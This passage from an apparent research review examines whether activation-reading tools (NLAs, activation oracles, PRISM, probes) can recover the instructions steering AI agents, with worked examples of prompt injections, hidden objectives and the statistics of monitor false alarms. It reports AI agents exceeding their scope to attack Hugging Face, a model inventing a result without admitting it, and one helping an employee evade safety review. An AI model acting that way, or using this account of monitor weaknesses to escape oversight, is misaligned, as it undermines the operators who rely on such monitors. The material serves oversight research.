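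Bazzani and Mossing did penalise them. For the last 50 steps of training an NLA for Qwen3-8B, they had Claude Opus 4.8 score each explanation from 1 to 9 for accuracy, comparing it with the text and with several continuations that they had sampled. They added this score s to the reward:

reward = −reconstruction error + 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the NLA became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had artificially inserted into the model's activations. When they used a similar reward throughout training, the NLA avoided errors by producing vague explanations, so they limited the reward to the end of training. The judge ignored any claim it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state. The method therefore doesn't directly correct claims about hidden aims, which are the claims an auditor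 most needs to trust.

They also gave the verbalizer more activations. The standard NLA receives one activation from layer 24, but it identified some secret words more reliably when given activations from earlier layers. Their version receives activations from layers 8 to 35, plus a weighted combination of layer-24 activations from earlier tokens. With the accuracy reward included, this version outperformed the standard NLA on most of their tests.

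Every test score improved during the first 100 training steps, but some then fell while reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may drop information useful to an auditor if other information helps more with reconstruction.

### Averaging over a long transcript

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, which limits how much of an agent's run it can cover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Reading a random sample takes less compute but can miss short passages, as in the blackmail test.

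Bazzani and Mossing instead average the activations over a window of neighbouring tokens and have the NLA describe the average. With 64-token windows, a transcript of ten thousand tokens needs 157 descriptions. The average preserves information better when that information persists across more tokens. When Qwen3-8B was hiding a secret word, the explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's turn than elsewhere, so wider windows diluted the signal and the NLA found the word less often.

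Averaging helped in a different test, where a broken tool made a clerical task impossible and the model invented a result without admitting it. Explanations with phrases such as "mock license records" were about equally likely at any token of the invented passage. Averaging over a wider window therefore made the NLA more likely to reveal the invention, until the window extended beyond the passage. The results varied a lot between training runs.

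Training the NLA partly on activations averaged over windows of up to 256 tokens made it better at finding the secret word in wide windows. If instructions behave the same way, a rule that an agent applies throughout a task should remain detectable after averaging, while a planted instruction that affects only a few tokens could be lost. An overseer might therefore need to read the same transcript with both narrow and wide windows.

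## Whether activation readings add anything to reading the text

An interpreter could produce a correct list of instructions without revealing anything that the text doesn't already show. Activations hold much information about the words that produced them, so an interpreter may roughly reconstruct those words and then infer the instructions from them, as any language model would. When it outputs that the office assistant must keep the party secret, it may only be repeating a line from the user's request. An overseer who has the request could read that line directly, which is easier and avoids the risk of a confabulated answer.

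Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this objection in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). They call information *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

### Answering from the input alone

Li and colleagues first repeated, on two models, the test of six kinds of factual question on which LatentQA's interpreter had beaten Patchscopes and linear probes. For example, the target model reads a text that mentions a country, and the interpreter has to name the country's currency from the activations. They added a baseline without activations, in which an ordinary copy of the target model received the input text and the question. The table shows average accuracy.

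| Target model | LatentQA's interpreter | Patchscopes | Ordinary copy reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The scoring may even understate the baseline, because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and a chat model often takes longer than that to give its answer.

So a high score on these questions doesn't show that an interpreter has read anything beyond the input text. But an interpreter can only recover the text and answer from it if the activations preserve enough of it. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama to rebuild the input text from the activations at layer 15, then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama. The ordinary Llama's accuracy averages 64 percent over the six kinds of question, the same as LatentQA's interpreter. Reconstructing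 the text would therefore be enough to explain the interpreter's score, though this doesn't prove that the interpreter does so.

A better test is to ask the interpreter about something that the target model has learned but the text doesn't contain. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people and asked the interpreter about each person's country, favourite food and so on. When these attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with a person's name, LatentQA's interpreter got the country right 72 percent of the time on Llama. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, accuracy fell to 3 percent. With invented names and attributes, the interpreter scored zero on all six attributes, although the target model had learned them.

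The interpreter seems to have answered from its own knowledge. After the shuffling, its answers agreed better with the original stereotypes than with what the target model had learned. In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the interpreter but not to the target. The interpreter's answers then matched those facts 12 to 45 percent of the time, though the target's activations couldn't have contained them. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers in the larger set of invented people that the researchers built for training interpreters.

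These experiments used models of about 8 billion weights and a narrowly trained interpreter. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on more varied data, and these could recover some biographical facts that a target model had learned in fine-tuning and that didn't appear in the input text.

The two shortcuts also matter to different degrees for instructions. An interpreter can produce "the assistant should be polite" from general knowledge, but its weights don't contain the fact that a particular user is planning a surprise party. That fact has to come from the activations, and it is unclear whether the interpreter extracts anything from them beyond a copy of the prompt.

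### The same words in different contexts

Bauer and colleagues call this kind of reconstruction *text inversion*. Activation oracles are likely to be good at it, because more than half of their training examples train them to predict the words near an activation.

One way to control for text inversion is to keep the words the same and change what came before them. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda did this in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), with pairs of problems in which one version left out a necessary fact. For example, one version might give the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other only its floor area. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in the target model's reasoning about both versions. The activations at these phrases can differ between the two versions, but the words don't reveal which version the model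 was working on.

In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact. This is a bad result for the oracle but not quite conclusive, because if the target model hadn't detected the gap either, its activations may have contained no sign of it.

The researchers also asked the oracle why a model was about to change its line of reasoning. About 10 percent of its answers were both correct and specific. After they removed cases a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5 percent remained. They then altered the earlier reasoning in 15 examples but kept the same words at the point where the oracle read the activations. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its answer, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before that point.

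In one experiment, the researchers added a "pirate" vector to the model's activations that was too weak to noticeably change its output. A language model that read the output found no change, but the oracle's answers revealed one. This is an advantage over reading the text, although the change was artificial.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have a similar problem. Bazzani and Mossing point out that an NLA could satisfy its training objective by repeating the original text word for word, since the reconstructor could then recompute the activation from it. When they gave an NLA activations from twelve neighbouring tokens, the longest run it copied from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The extra copying didn't noticeably lower its final scores on their tests.

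Bauer and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that activations help a monitor. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model, so another copy that reads the same text computes the same activations. With the same training, that copy might answer the same questions just as well without being given the target's activations. They tested this early in their project and found similar performance, but they were too unsure of the experiment to offer it as strong evidence.

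If the result held on all tasks, they think oracles would still be useful for research, for example to find out whether a particular activation contains some piece of information. But oracles would have no advantage over text readers as monitors.

They found that an oracle can explain a change of course better than Qwen3-8B reading the full text, but the oracle had trained on questions about activations and Qwen had no comparable training, so the result doesn't settle whether activations add anything to the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, recommends that evaluations routinely test the oracle without activations.

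### What PRISM adds to the response

PRISM receives activations only from the tokens of the response, so it can be compared with reading either the response or the prompt. For the first comparison, Gressel and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 the response and asked it to list the instructions behind it. Their 1,000 test prompts included equal numbers of ordinary requests, requests with many constraints, hidden objectives and prompt injections. The second column of figures counts only the covert and injected instructions.

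| System | Coverage, all instructions | Coverage, covert and injected instructions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading the response | 0.590 | 0.546 | 0.361 |
| LatentQA | 0.442 | 0.356 | 0.434 |
| Activation Oracles | 0.536 | 0.448 | 0.532 |
| PRISM after supervised training only | 0.691 | 0.672 | 0.653 |
| PRISM | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.754 |

GPT-5.5 found more of the covert and injected instructions than LatentQA or Activation Oracles, so having activations was not an advantage by itself. GPT-5.5 found considerably fewer than PRISM.

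GPT-5.5's low reward is misleading. Its hallucination rate was zero, so the length penalty must account for the whole gap between its coverage and its reward:

0.590 − 0.361 = 0.229

At 0.15 per bullet, that is an average of about 1.5 bullets outside the permitted range. On ordinary requests the penalty was 0.523, or about 3.5 bullets. GPT-5.5's lists must have been too long, because these prompts contain a single task and a list can hardly be too short for them. With one reference instruction, the limit is 1.5 bullets, so a list of five would receive almost exactly this penalty. PRISM had trained on this reward and learned to keep its lists short.

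Coverage is therefore the fairer comparison, though it slightly favours GPT-5.5, since a longer list has more chances to match something.

Training may also explain part of PRISM's lead in coverage. On injected instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.536 and PRISM scored 0.520 after supervised training. Reinforcement learning then raised PRISM's score to 0.676, using the same kind of activations. A text reader trained with the same reward might improve too, but Gressel and colleagues didn't train one. The evidence that activations add information is stronger for hidden objectives, where PRISM scored 0.824 before any reinforcement learning and GPT-5.5 scored 0.556. That gap probably reflects information that GPT-5.5 couldn't find in the response.

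### Cutting the response off from the prompt

That information most likely comes from the prompt through attention. Gressel and colleagues tested this by keeping the target model's original response and recomputing its activations under two conditions. In one, they blocked the response's tokens from attending to the prompt. In the other, they replaced the user's message with a neutral placeholder and kept the system prompt. The table shows coverage of all instructions, with GPT-5.5 for comparison.

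| System and condition | Ordinary requests | Many constraints | Hidden objectives | Injections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, normal | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.646 | 0.685 | 0.767 |
| PRISM, attention to prompt blocked | 0.930 | 0.481 | 0.328 | 0.412 | 0.538 |
| PRISM, user prompt removed | 0.834 | 0.322 | 0.227 | 0.387 | 0.443 |
| GPT-5.5, reading the response | 0.919 | 0.444 | 0.461 | 0.536 | 0.590 |

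With attention blocked, PRISM keeps about 70 percent of its normal coverage. The remaining coverage must come from the words of the response, which the prompt influenced. Coverage of ordinary requests falls very little, because an answer usually makes the question obvious, but coverage of hidden objectives falls by about half.

PRISM also does worse than GPT-5.5 on average when neither can use the prompt. This fits the idea that PRISM normally does better because its activations contain information from the prompt.

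Gressel and colleagues warn that both conditions are unlike anything in PRISM's training, and they treat the results as tests of robustness, not as a precise division between the prompt's contribution and the response's. One result suggests they are right to be careful. Removing the user's message should do less damage than blocking attention to the whole prompt, since the response's tokens can still attend to the system prompt, but it did more damage in every category, including hidden objectives, which operators usually set in the system prompt. A response that doesn't fit the placeholder before it may produce unusual activations that PRISM can't read well. Blocking attention may have a similar effect, in which case the fall from 0.767 to 0.538 overstates how much PRISM depends on the prompt.

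### The reader who has the prompt

Gressel and colleagues don't report a score for a reader that receives both the prompt and the response. That comparison matters most to many overseers, since the operator of an agent will normally have both.

A reader with access to the prompt should score very high, because Qwen3.5-9B wrote the reference lists by reading the prompts, and anyone could run the same extraction and get nearly the same list. PRISM has to infer the list from activations, and it misses almost a quarter of it. The lists include only what the prompt states, so even a perfect score couldn't show that PRISM gives an overseer more information than the prompt does. Showing that would require reference lists that include goals the model inferred or adopted for itself.

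PRISM would be more valuable to an auditor who lacks the prompt. This seems fairly unusual, because whoever records the activations has to run the model on the prompt and could save the text too. An operator might give an outside auditor the activations but withhold the prompt to keep it confidential. But Gressel and colleagues warn that methods like theirs could expose proprietary system prompts and private details of a user's task, so withholding the prompt might not keep it fully confidential.

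### Goals and knowledge that the text doesn't state

A better reply to the objection is that some goals aren't in any text the overseer can read. In the auditing game with Claude Haiku 3.5, the hidden motive came from training, and auditors without the training data found it more often when they had an NLA.

Researchers had implanted that motive, but *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar benefit with behaviour that nobody had implanted. Claude models searched a target model's responses for anything unexpected, then edited the prompt to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the function's inputs were called "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min". In another case, a model invented a file name because its system prompt required it to output only the tool call.

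A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each transcript and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether its predictions improved when it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three helped, whether the target was Gemma or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

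The tools improved some of the predictor's answers, but misled it about as often. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, without connecting them. The NLA's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

This test puts activation readings at a disadvantage because every cause it covers is in the prompt, where a reader of the transcript can already see it. In the auditing game, the cause was in the model's weights. The two results are therefore compatible, and suggest that activation readings are most likely to help with goals acquired in training. We don't know how often deployed agents have such goals.

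Activations may also help when the text contains the evidence but the reader can't use it. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with what they call *latent knowledge*, information that a model uses to predict text but can't reliably report when asked. They chose three facts about the writer of a document: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

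Researchers asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings. In one condition it read the document, and in the other it read only an NLA's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's own activations at four to eight random positions. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document. Simple text inversion can't easily explain this, because a few partial reconstructions of the document should be less useful to Qwen3-8B than the document itself.

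Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen when it read the documents without any descriptions, so a stronger reader could find much of what the NLA added for Qwen in the text itself. An overseer who uses a capable model to check a weaker agent may therefore gain little from activations. The gain could be larger when the agent is the most capable model available, because the overseer then has no stronger reader, but Bazzani and Mossing ran this test only on activations from Qwen3-8B.

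Part of the gain may not have come from the activations. The NLA began its training on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which picked out the features of each text most useful for predicting what came next. This may have taught the NLA to identify and state facts about writers that Qwen, as a chat model, doesn't usually mention. Qwen also received eight sampled descriptions for each position, which gave it many chances to find a consistent hint. To separate these effects, someone would need to train a copy of Qwen3-8B on the same summaries, have it describe the text without activations, and see whether those descriptions help as much.

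## Whether a recovered instruction is one the model acts on

An interpreter can list an instruction correctly, and even add something that the text doesn't show, without establishing whether the instruction changed what the model did. PRISM's scores don't measure this, because its reference lists come from the prompts alone. An instruction that the model ignores stays on the list, and PRISM's report of it still counts as correct.

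### Instructions that the model refused

Gressel and colleagues considered using two public benchmarks: WildJailbreak, which includes disguised harmful requests, and DeceptionBench, which tests for deceptive behaviour in realistic scenarios. Qwen3.5-9B refused almost every prompt, producing a successful response to none of 1,500 WildJailbreak prompts and 9 of 300 DeceptionBench prompts. For their main tests, the researchers therefore wrote their own prompts and kept only those where Qwen followed the injected or covert instruction.

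They still ran PRISM on the refusals. The table compares its coverage of adversarial instructions in the two situations.

| Kind of instruction | Qwen followed it | Qwen almost always refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Covert goal | 0.844 (the researchers' own prompts) | 0.871 (DeceptionBench) |
| Injection or disguised harmful request | 0.676 (the researchers' own prompts) | 0.615 (WildJailbreak) |

PRISM recovered these instructions about as well when Qwen refused them as when it carried them out, so its lists include instructions that the model rejected. The columns use different prompts, so the small differences between them mean little. Some of the coverage may come from the wording of the refusals, since a model declining to write a phishing email often mentions the email. Gressel and colleagues report no score for a text reader on these benchmarks, so we can't tell how much the wording contributed.

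In one example, a user asked for a role-play and supplied a developer's brief with seven clauses. Qwen declined the request on policy grounds. PRISM listed the brief, while the other interpreters described the refusal. PRISM matched the reference list better, but an overseer would have learned more about what the assistant was doing from the others. The rule that mattered most in that response was probably something like "decline requests of this kind", which wasn't on the reference list because it came from Qwen's training.

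The first version of the PRISM paper, from June 2026, defined the task as finding the instructions "currently steering" the model's behaviour. In the revised version, Gressel and colleagues refer instead to instructions represented during generation, and they leave identifying which of these the model acts on to future work. The revised wording fits the evidence much better.

### What an alarm is worth

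Suppose PRISM's list for the office assistant includes the planted instruction to recommend a calendar product. The chance that the assistant obeyed it is

P(obeyed | reported) = a·p / (a·p + b·(1 − p))

where p is the share of injections that the agent obeys, and a and b are the rates at which the interpreter reports obeyed and resisted injections. If a and b are equal, they cancel and the answer is p, so the report is no evidence about obedience at all.

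We can use 0.676 and 0.615 from the table as rough values for a and b. If the agent obeys 2 percent of injections, then out of 1,000 injections the interpreter would report about 616. The agent would have obeyed about 14 of those, or 2.2 percent, which is hardly more than the 2 percent it obeys overall.

An alarm about a resisted injection is still useful because it alerts the operator to an attack, and the operator can block the source before the agent encounters a version that works. Removing the document is the right response to a resisted injection, but if the agent obeyed, the operator may need to stop it and undo what it did.

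For many injections, the overseer can tell whether the model followed the instruction by reading its output, for example by checking whether the email recommends the product. This is harder for a prohibition or a well-hidden goal, which are also the cases where activations are most attractive as evidence.

### Signals that a model will comply

One way to tell whether a model will act on a recovered instruction is to look for a separate sign of compliance in its activations. In *Do LLMs know internally when they follow or do not follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations from before the model had written anything. The probes were trained to separate prompts whose instructions the model then followed from those where it failed. The instructions were ones a program can check, such as avoiding a keyword.

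The probes worked on new tasks but not on new types of instruction. This seriously limits their use for monitoring, since operators and attackers can write instructions of any type.

The researchers tested whether the probe's direction affects behaviour by adding it to each model's last-layer activations. The share of instructions followed rose from 58 to 64 percent on Mistral-7B and from 57 to 59 percent on Llama-2-7B, and two other models had gains between these. Adding random directions lowered the share on all four models. The probe's direction therefore seems to have a small influence on behaviour. The researchers had fitted it to the same prompts they used for this test. When they used separate prompts, the results were similar but slightly worse.

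It is less clear what the direction represents. Heo and colleagues found that rewording a prompt moved the activations along this direction more than changing how difficult the task or the instruction was, so the probe may partly detect whether a prompt's phrasing suits the model.

Complying with an instruction also differs from being influenced by it. A response that avoids a forbidden word passes the check even if the model would never have used the word. Conflicting instructions are more informative here, because the model can't satisfy both. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies how models represent the ranking of instructions, using probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The best of them used the direction

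θ = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the two outcomes, and Σ describes how activations vary within each outcome. Its score peaked at 0.97. *How Language Models Choose Sides* treats this as less impressive than it looks, because a model that produces both outcomes must encode the difference somewhere. The fairer comparison is with a baseline that uses only surface features of the input, and the probe beat that by 17 points.

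A probe like this could complement an interpreter. In the NanoGPT incident, an interpreter might have listed both OpenAI's and the contest's rules about where to post, and a probe might have predicted which one the model would follow. Nobody has shown that this works on a real agent, and other probes have done poorly on unfamiliar data, so this one might too.

### Whether a misleading hint caused an error

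Bazzani and Mossing directly tested whether an interpreter can identify the cause of a model's answer. They showed Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions in a row. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. Qwen sometimes answered the last question wrongly, either because it followed the square or because it would have made the same mistake without it.

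To find out which, the researchers asked each question five times with the misleading square and five times without it. They counted an error as influenced if Qwen chose the marked option with the square and answered correctly without it. They counted it as uninfluenced if Qwen gave the same wrong answer with and without the square. They kept only questions that Qwen answered the same way in at least four of the five samples, which left 438 errors of each kind, matched for difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 then read an NLA's description of the activation at the last square and estimated the chance that the hint had influenced the answer.

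An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar transcripts, but its only question was whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text. The new question is about what Qwen would have done with a different prompt. Scores on the new question stopped improving early in training, and the changes that improved the NLA on most other tests didn't raise them.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and that the NLA's output may already include all of it. They may also have read the activation at the wrong token. Qwen computes the activation at the square before it processes any later options or chooses an answer, so the hint's full influence may not be visible there yet.

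### Predicting the effect of an edit

Bazzani and Mossing support their suggestion by citing the prompt-edit study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which three activation-reading tools failed to help a predictor. The study's method is a good model for testing instructions. For each surprising behaviour, the researchers fix one yes-or-no question that a judge can answer from a single response. They sample 30 responses to the original prompt and 30 to the edited one, then compare how often the answer is yes. They count an edit as mattering if the rate changes by at least 50 percentage points and as not mattering if it changes by at most 15, and they exclude edits that fall in between.

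With Gemma-3-27B as the target, Claude Opus 4.8 reached an AUC of 0.814 with the transcript alone, 0.810 with an activation oracle, 0.808 with an NLA and 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder. Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUC fell from 0.793 with the transcript alone to 0.654 with the NLA.

The NLA's descriptions did contain hints about causes. A judge found at least one supporting hint for 47 percent of the edits that mattered, but also for 30 percent of those that didn't. Adding the hints to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by just 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

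Some of the NLA's descriptions were misleading. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool. The NLA described Gemma as generating examples of famous streamers, so Opus concluded that changing the default would make no difference. But changing it stopped Gemma from looking up the channel. Opus had leaned towards the right answer when it had only the transcript.

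Training models on the outcomes of such experiments worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and both did nearly as well as Opus did when reading the same transcripts. To test whether the models relied on knowledge of their own internals, the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict each other. Each predicted the other model as well as that model predicted itself. The models therefore seem to have learned regularities in how a model behaves, which an outside reader can learn too.

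These results also affect how auditors should interpret claims about what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a tool that suggests a model saw its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it seen the bypass as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They also warn that auditors often take readings after the model has acted, when a representation of past deception may be quite different from an intent to deceive. PRISM has the same problem because it usually takes its snapshot at the end of a response. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

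### Deleting one instruction at a time

The simplest such test is to delete an instruction and see how the responses change. Suppose a shop's assistant answers a customer's question about a laptop. The operator has told it to be polite and not to mention the price. A product review it retrieves contains a planted instruction to recommend an extended warranty. An overseer samples 20 responses to the full prompt, then 20 more with each instruction deleted in turn. The counts below are invented.

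| Instruction | What the overseer counts | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not mention the price | Responses that mention the price | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Be polite | Polite responses | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Recommend the warranty (planted) | Responses that recommend it | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The model acts on the ban on mentioning the price. All 14 mentions of the price came in responses generated without the ban, and the chance of that would be less than two in a million if the ban had no effect. "Be polite" makes no visible difference, because the model is polite anyway. An interpreter that listed the planted instruction would correctly report what the activations represent, but the overseer would have no reason to stop the assistant, because it doesn't carry out that instruction.

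Twenty responses are enough only for large effects. The standard error of the difference between two rates is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 20 runs per condition and rates near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 16 points, so a real change of 20 points could look like noise. Rare behaviour is a bigger problem. Suppose a rule against deleting files prevents a disastrous deletion that would otherwise happen in 1 run out of 100. In 20 runs without the rule, the overseer would have an 82 percent chance of seeing no deletions and might conclude that the rule does nothing.

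The result also depends on what the overseer counts. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that "the behavior" of a language model is hard to define because even its simplest output is in effect a whole document. If the assistant ignored the planted instruction but warned the customer about it, a count of warnings would show a large effect. The same is true of the refused requests in WildJailbreak, since deleting the harmful request would also remove the refusal. To learn whether the model obeyed, the overseer has to count the instructed behaviour.

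But an instruction can also have effects beyond the behaviour it specifies. In one case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model helped an employee covertly get around safety review and legal oversight. They traced this to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold". An interpreter could report that instruction correctly without giving an overseer any reason to worry, and a deletion test that counted only direct or honest answers would miss the effect. Their method avoids both problems by starting from the surprising behaviour and searching for its cause.

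Deletion could also supply the training labels that PRISM lacks. Researchers could run the test on every instruction in its training set and keep only the operative ones in the reference lists. With about 280,000 prompts, 3.6 instructions per prompt (the average in the researchers' audit) and 20 responses per condition, this would take

280,000 × (3.6 + 1) × 20 ≈ 26 million responses

A smaller set would be more practical. Karvonen and colleagues likewise suggest training existing interpreters on the results of their edits, though this will help only if the activations contain the causal information.

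### What deletion misses

Deleting one instruction at a time gives the wrong answer when two instructions have the same effect. If both the operator and the customer ask the assistant not to mention the price, deleting either request leaves the other in force. The assistant still never mentions the price, so both requests look inert. Their effect would show only if both were deleted together.

One instruction can also block another. Suppose the assistant ignores the planted instruction only because the operator has forbidden it to sell extras. Deleting the planted instruction changes nothing, so the overseer might dismiss it, but the assistant would start following it as soon as the operator relaxed the rule. To catch all such interactions, an overseer would have to test every subset of the instructions. Six instructions have 64 subsets, which would take 1,280 responses at 20 per subset,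 compared with 140 for single deletions. Twenty instructions have more than a million subsets, so in practice an overseer would have to choose a few combinations that seem likely to matter.

The edit can give a misleading result. Removing a sentence may leave a later one referring to nothing, or change the tone of the whole prompt. Karvonen and colleagues checked their edits and found that about one in ten had changed more than one thing, and about one in ten gave a result that didn't reproduce when an agent repeated the edit.

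An overseer can't delete a goal from the prompt if it isn't written there, but can sometimes delete its source. If the office assistant stops inventing a pretext for the meeting once the ban on mentioning the party is removed, the ban probably led to the pretext. For the agents that attacked Hugging Face, an overseer could remove the passage about a grader from the benchmark's paper, rerun the agents somewhere safe, and see whether they still took an interest in the scorer.

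If a model acquired a goal in training, the prompt contains no instruction to delete. An auditor can instead change the activations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they replaced a reward with a penalty, but then has to show that the change affected only the supposed goal. An interpreter can at least help the auditor choose which goal to test. The hardest cases are those where no edit changes only the supposed cause. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Making the prompt look less like a test also changes the task, so if the behaviour changes, the auditor can't be sure that the suspicion was the cause.

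## What it takes to run an instruction monitor on a deployed agent

An operator can't run deletion tests on every live session, because each test takes dozens of extra responses. A monitor therefore has to work from a single run, be fast enough to stop a harmful action, and raise few enough false alarms for people to check them. Gressel and colleagues point out that recovering an instruction doesn't settle whether to block the agent, refer the case to someone or do nothing, so the operator has to add a procedure for making that decision.

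### Comparing the recovered list with the authorised one

One procedure is to compare the interpreter's list with an authorised list of everything the operator and user have asked for. A language model can extract the authorised list from the system prompt and the user's request, much as Qwen extracted PRISM's reference lists. It shouldn't read emails, web pages or other retrieved material at this stage, because it might then add a planted instruction to the authorised list. A judge matches the two lists by meaning and flags the differences. For the office assistant, the result might look like this:

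| Instruction | On the authorised list | On the recovered list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the colleague | Yes | Yes | No flag |
| Be polite | Yes | Yes | No flag |
| Give the meeting date | Yes | Yes | No flag |
| Do not reveal the party | Yes | No | Possibly a dropped rule |
| Recommend the calendar product | No | Yes | Possibly an injection |
| Offer an innocent reason for the meeting | No | Yes | Possibly an injection, though the assistant inferred it |

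Cases like the last row are difficult for this method because agents infer subgoals all the time, and most are harmless steps towards what the user wants. The judge has to decide whether each addition serves an authorised instruction. A strict judge will raise false alarms about ordinary planning, but a lenient one may miss real injections. The authorised list can also change during a run, for example when the user asks the assistant to carry out the action items in the notes.

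An added instruction can matter even if nobody planted it. In the NanoGPT incident, the comparison might have flagged the contest's rule about submitting through GitHub, which OpenAI had not authorised.

A flag should normally lead to a second check before anyone stops the agent. If the monitor flags an added instruction, a person or another model can search the retrieved documents for its source. If they find it, the operator also learns which document to block. If the monitor flags a missing rule, the operator could repeat the rule to the agent. This takes little effort, so it is reasonable even when the evidence is weak.

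### When an authorised rule is missing

The evidence usually will be weak. As an illustration, suppose a session has six authorised instructions and the agent is following all of them. Suppose also that PRISM recovers each one with a probability of 0.767, its average coverage, independently of the others. The chance that it lists all six is

0.767⁶ ≈ 0.20

About 80 percent of clean runs would therefore have at least one rule missing from the list. In practice, PRISM's omissions probably cluster in difficult sessions, so more than 20 percent of the lists might be complete, but the average would still be 1.4 missing rules per session.

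Now suppose that the agent really drops a particular rule in 1 percent of runs, and that PRISM never lists a rule the agent has dropped. If the rule is missing from the list, the chance that the agent has dropped it is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.233) ≈ 4%

Even this is optimistic, because PRISM can list instructions that the model isn't following. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that the attack was out of scope, so a good interpreter would probably have listed the scope restriction while the agents were breaking it.

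A change between readings might be more informative. If PRISM listed a rule at each of an agent's first ten steps and then stopped listing it, the operator would have more reason to worry than if it had never listed the rule. But Gressel and colleagues tested PRISM on separate responses, so we don't know how stable its lists would be from one step to the next.

### False alarms among ordinary sessions

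Additions are more useful as evidence, but injections may be rare. Suppose 100 of an operator's 100,000 sessions contain an injection and the monitor detects 68 percent of those sessions, close to PRISM's coverage of injected instructions. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. The figures in the table are hypothetical.

| False-alarm rate in clean sessions | False alarms | Correct alarms | Precision |
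|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 68 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 68 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 68 | 87% |

At a rate of 1 percent, someone would have to check about 16 alarms for each real injection. The monitor misses 32 injections in every row.

Gressel and colleagues don't report PRISM's false-alarm rate, only that 2 percent of the items it listed were unsupported. If every list had six items and the errors were independent, about 11 percent of lists (1 − 0.98⁶) would contain at least one unsupported item. The false-alarm rate could be lower than that, because many unsupported items wouldn't look like an injection, and on ordinary single-task requests only 0.2 percent of items were unsupported. It could also be higher, because the judge counts an item as supported if it fits the response, so an inferred subgoal could raise an alarm without counting as an error.

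An operator would have to measure the false-alarm rate by running the whole procedure on clean sessions. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.01 percent, the operator would need about 30,000 clean sessions without a single false alarm. PRISM's main test set has 500 prompts without an injection or hidden objective, and even with no false alarms on those, the operator could only conclude that the rate is below about 0.6 percent.

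A written list has no threshold to raise, as a probe does, but the operator could sample several lists and act only on items that appear in most of them. A second check can also filter out false alarms. Suppose the monitor has a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and a second check dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms while keeping 90 percent of the correct ones. The operator would be left with about 10 false alarms and 61 correct ones, a precision of 86 percent, but would miss seven more injections.

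Reading an agent's activations repeatedly during a session raises the chance of a false alarm. With 50 readings per session, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent per reading becomes about 0.5 percent per session if errors are independent. Over 100,000 sessions, that would produce about 500 false alarms, compared with 10 if each session were read once.

### What each reading costs

PRISM takes little compute to train. Gressel and colleagues used one workstation-class GPU for about 27 hours of supervised training, including recording the activations, and about 38 hours of reinforcement learning. PRISM also needs little extra memory because it shares the target model's weights. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) take more compute because Anthropic has to train two copies of a language model with reinforcement learning.

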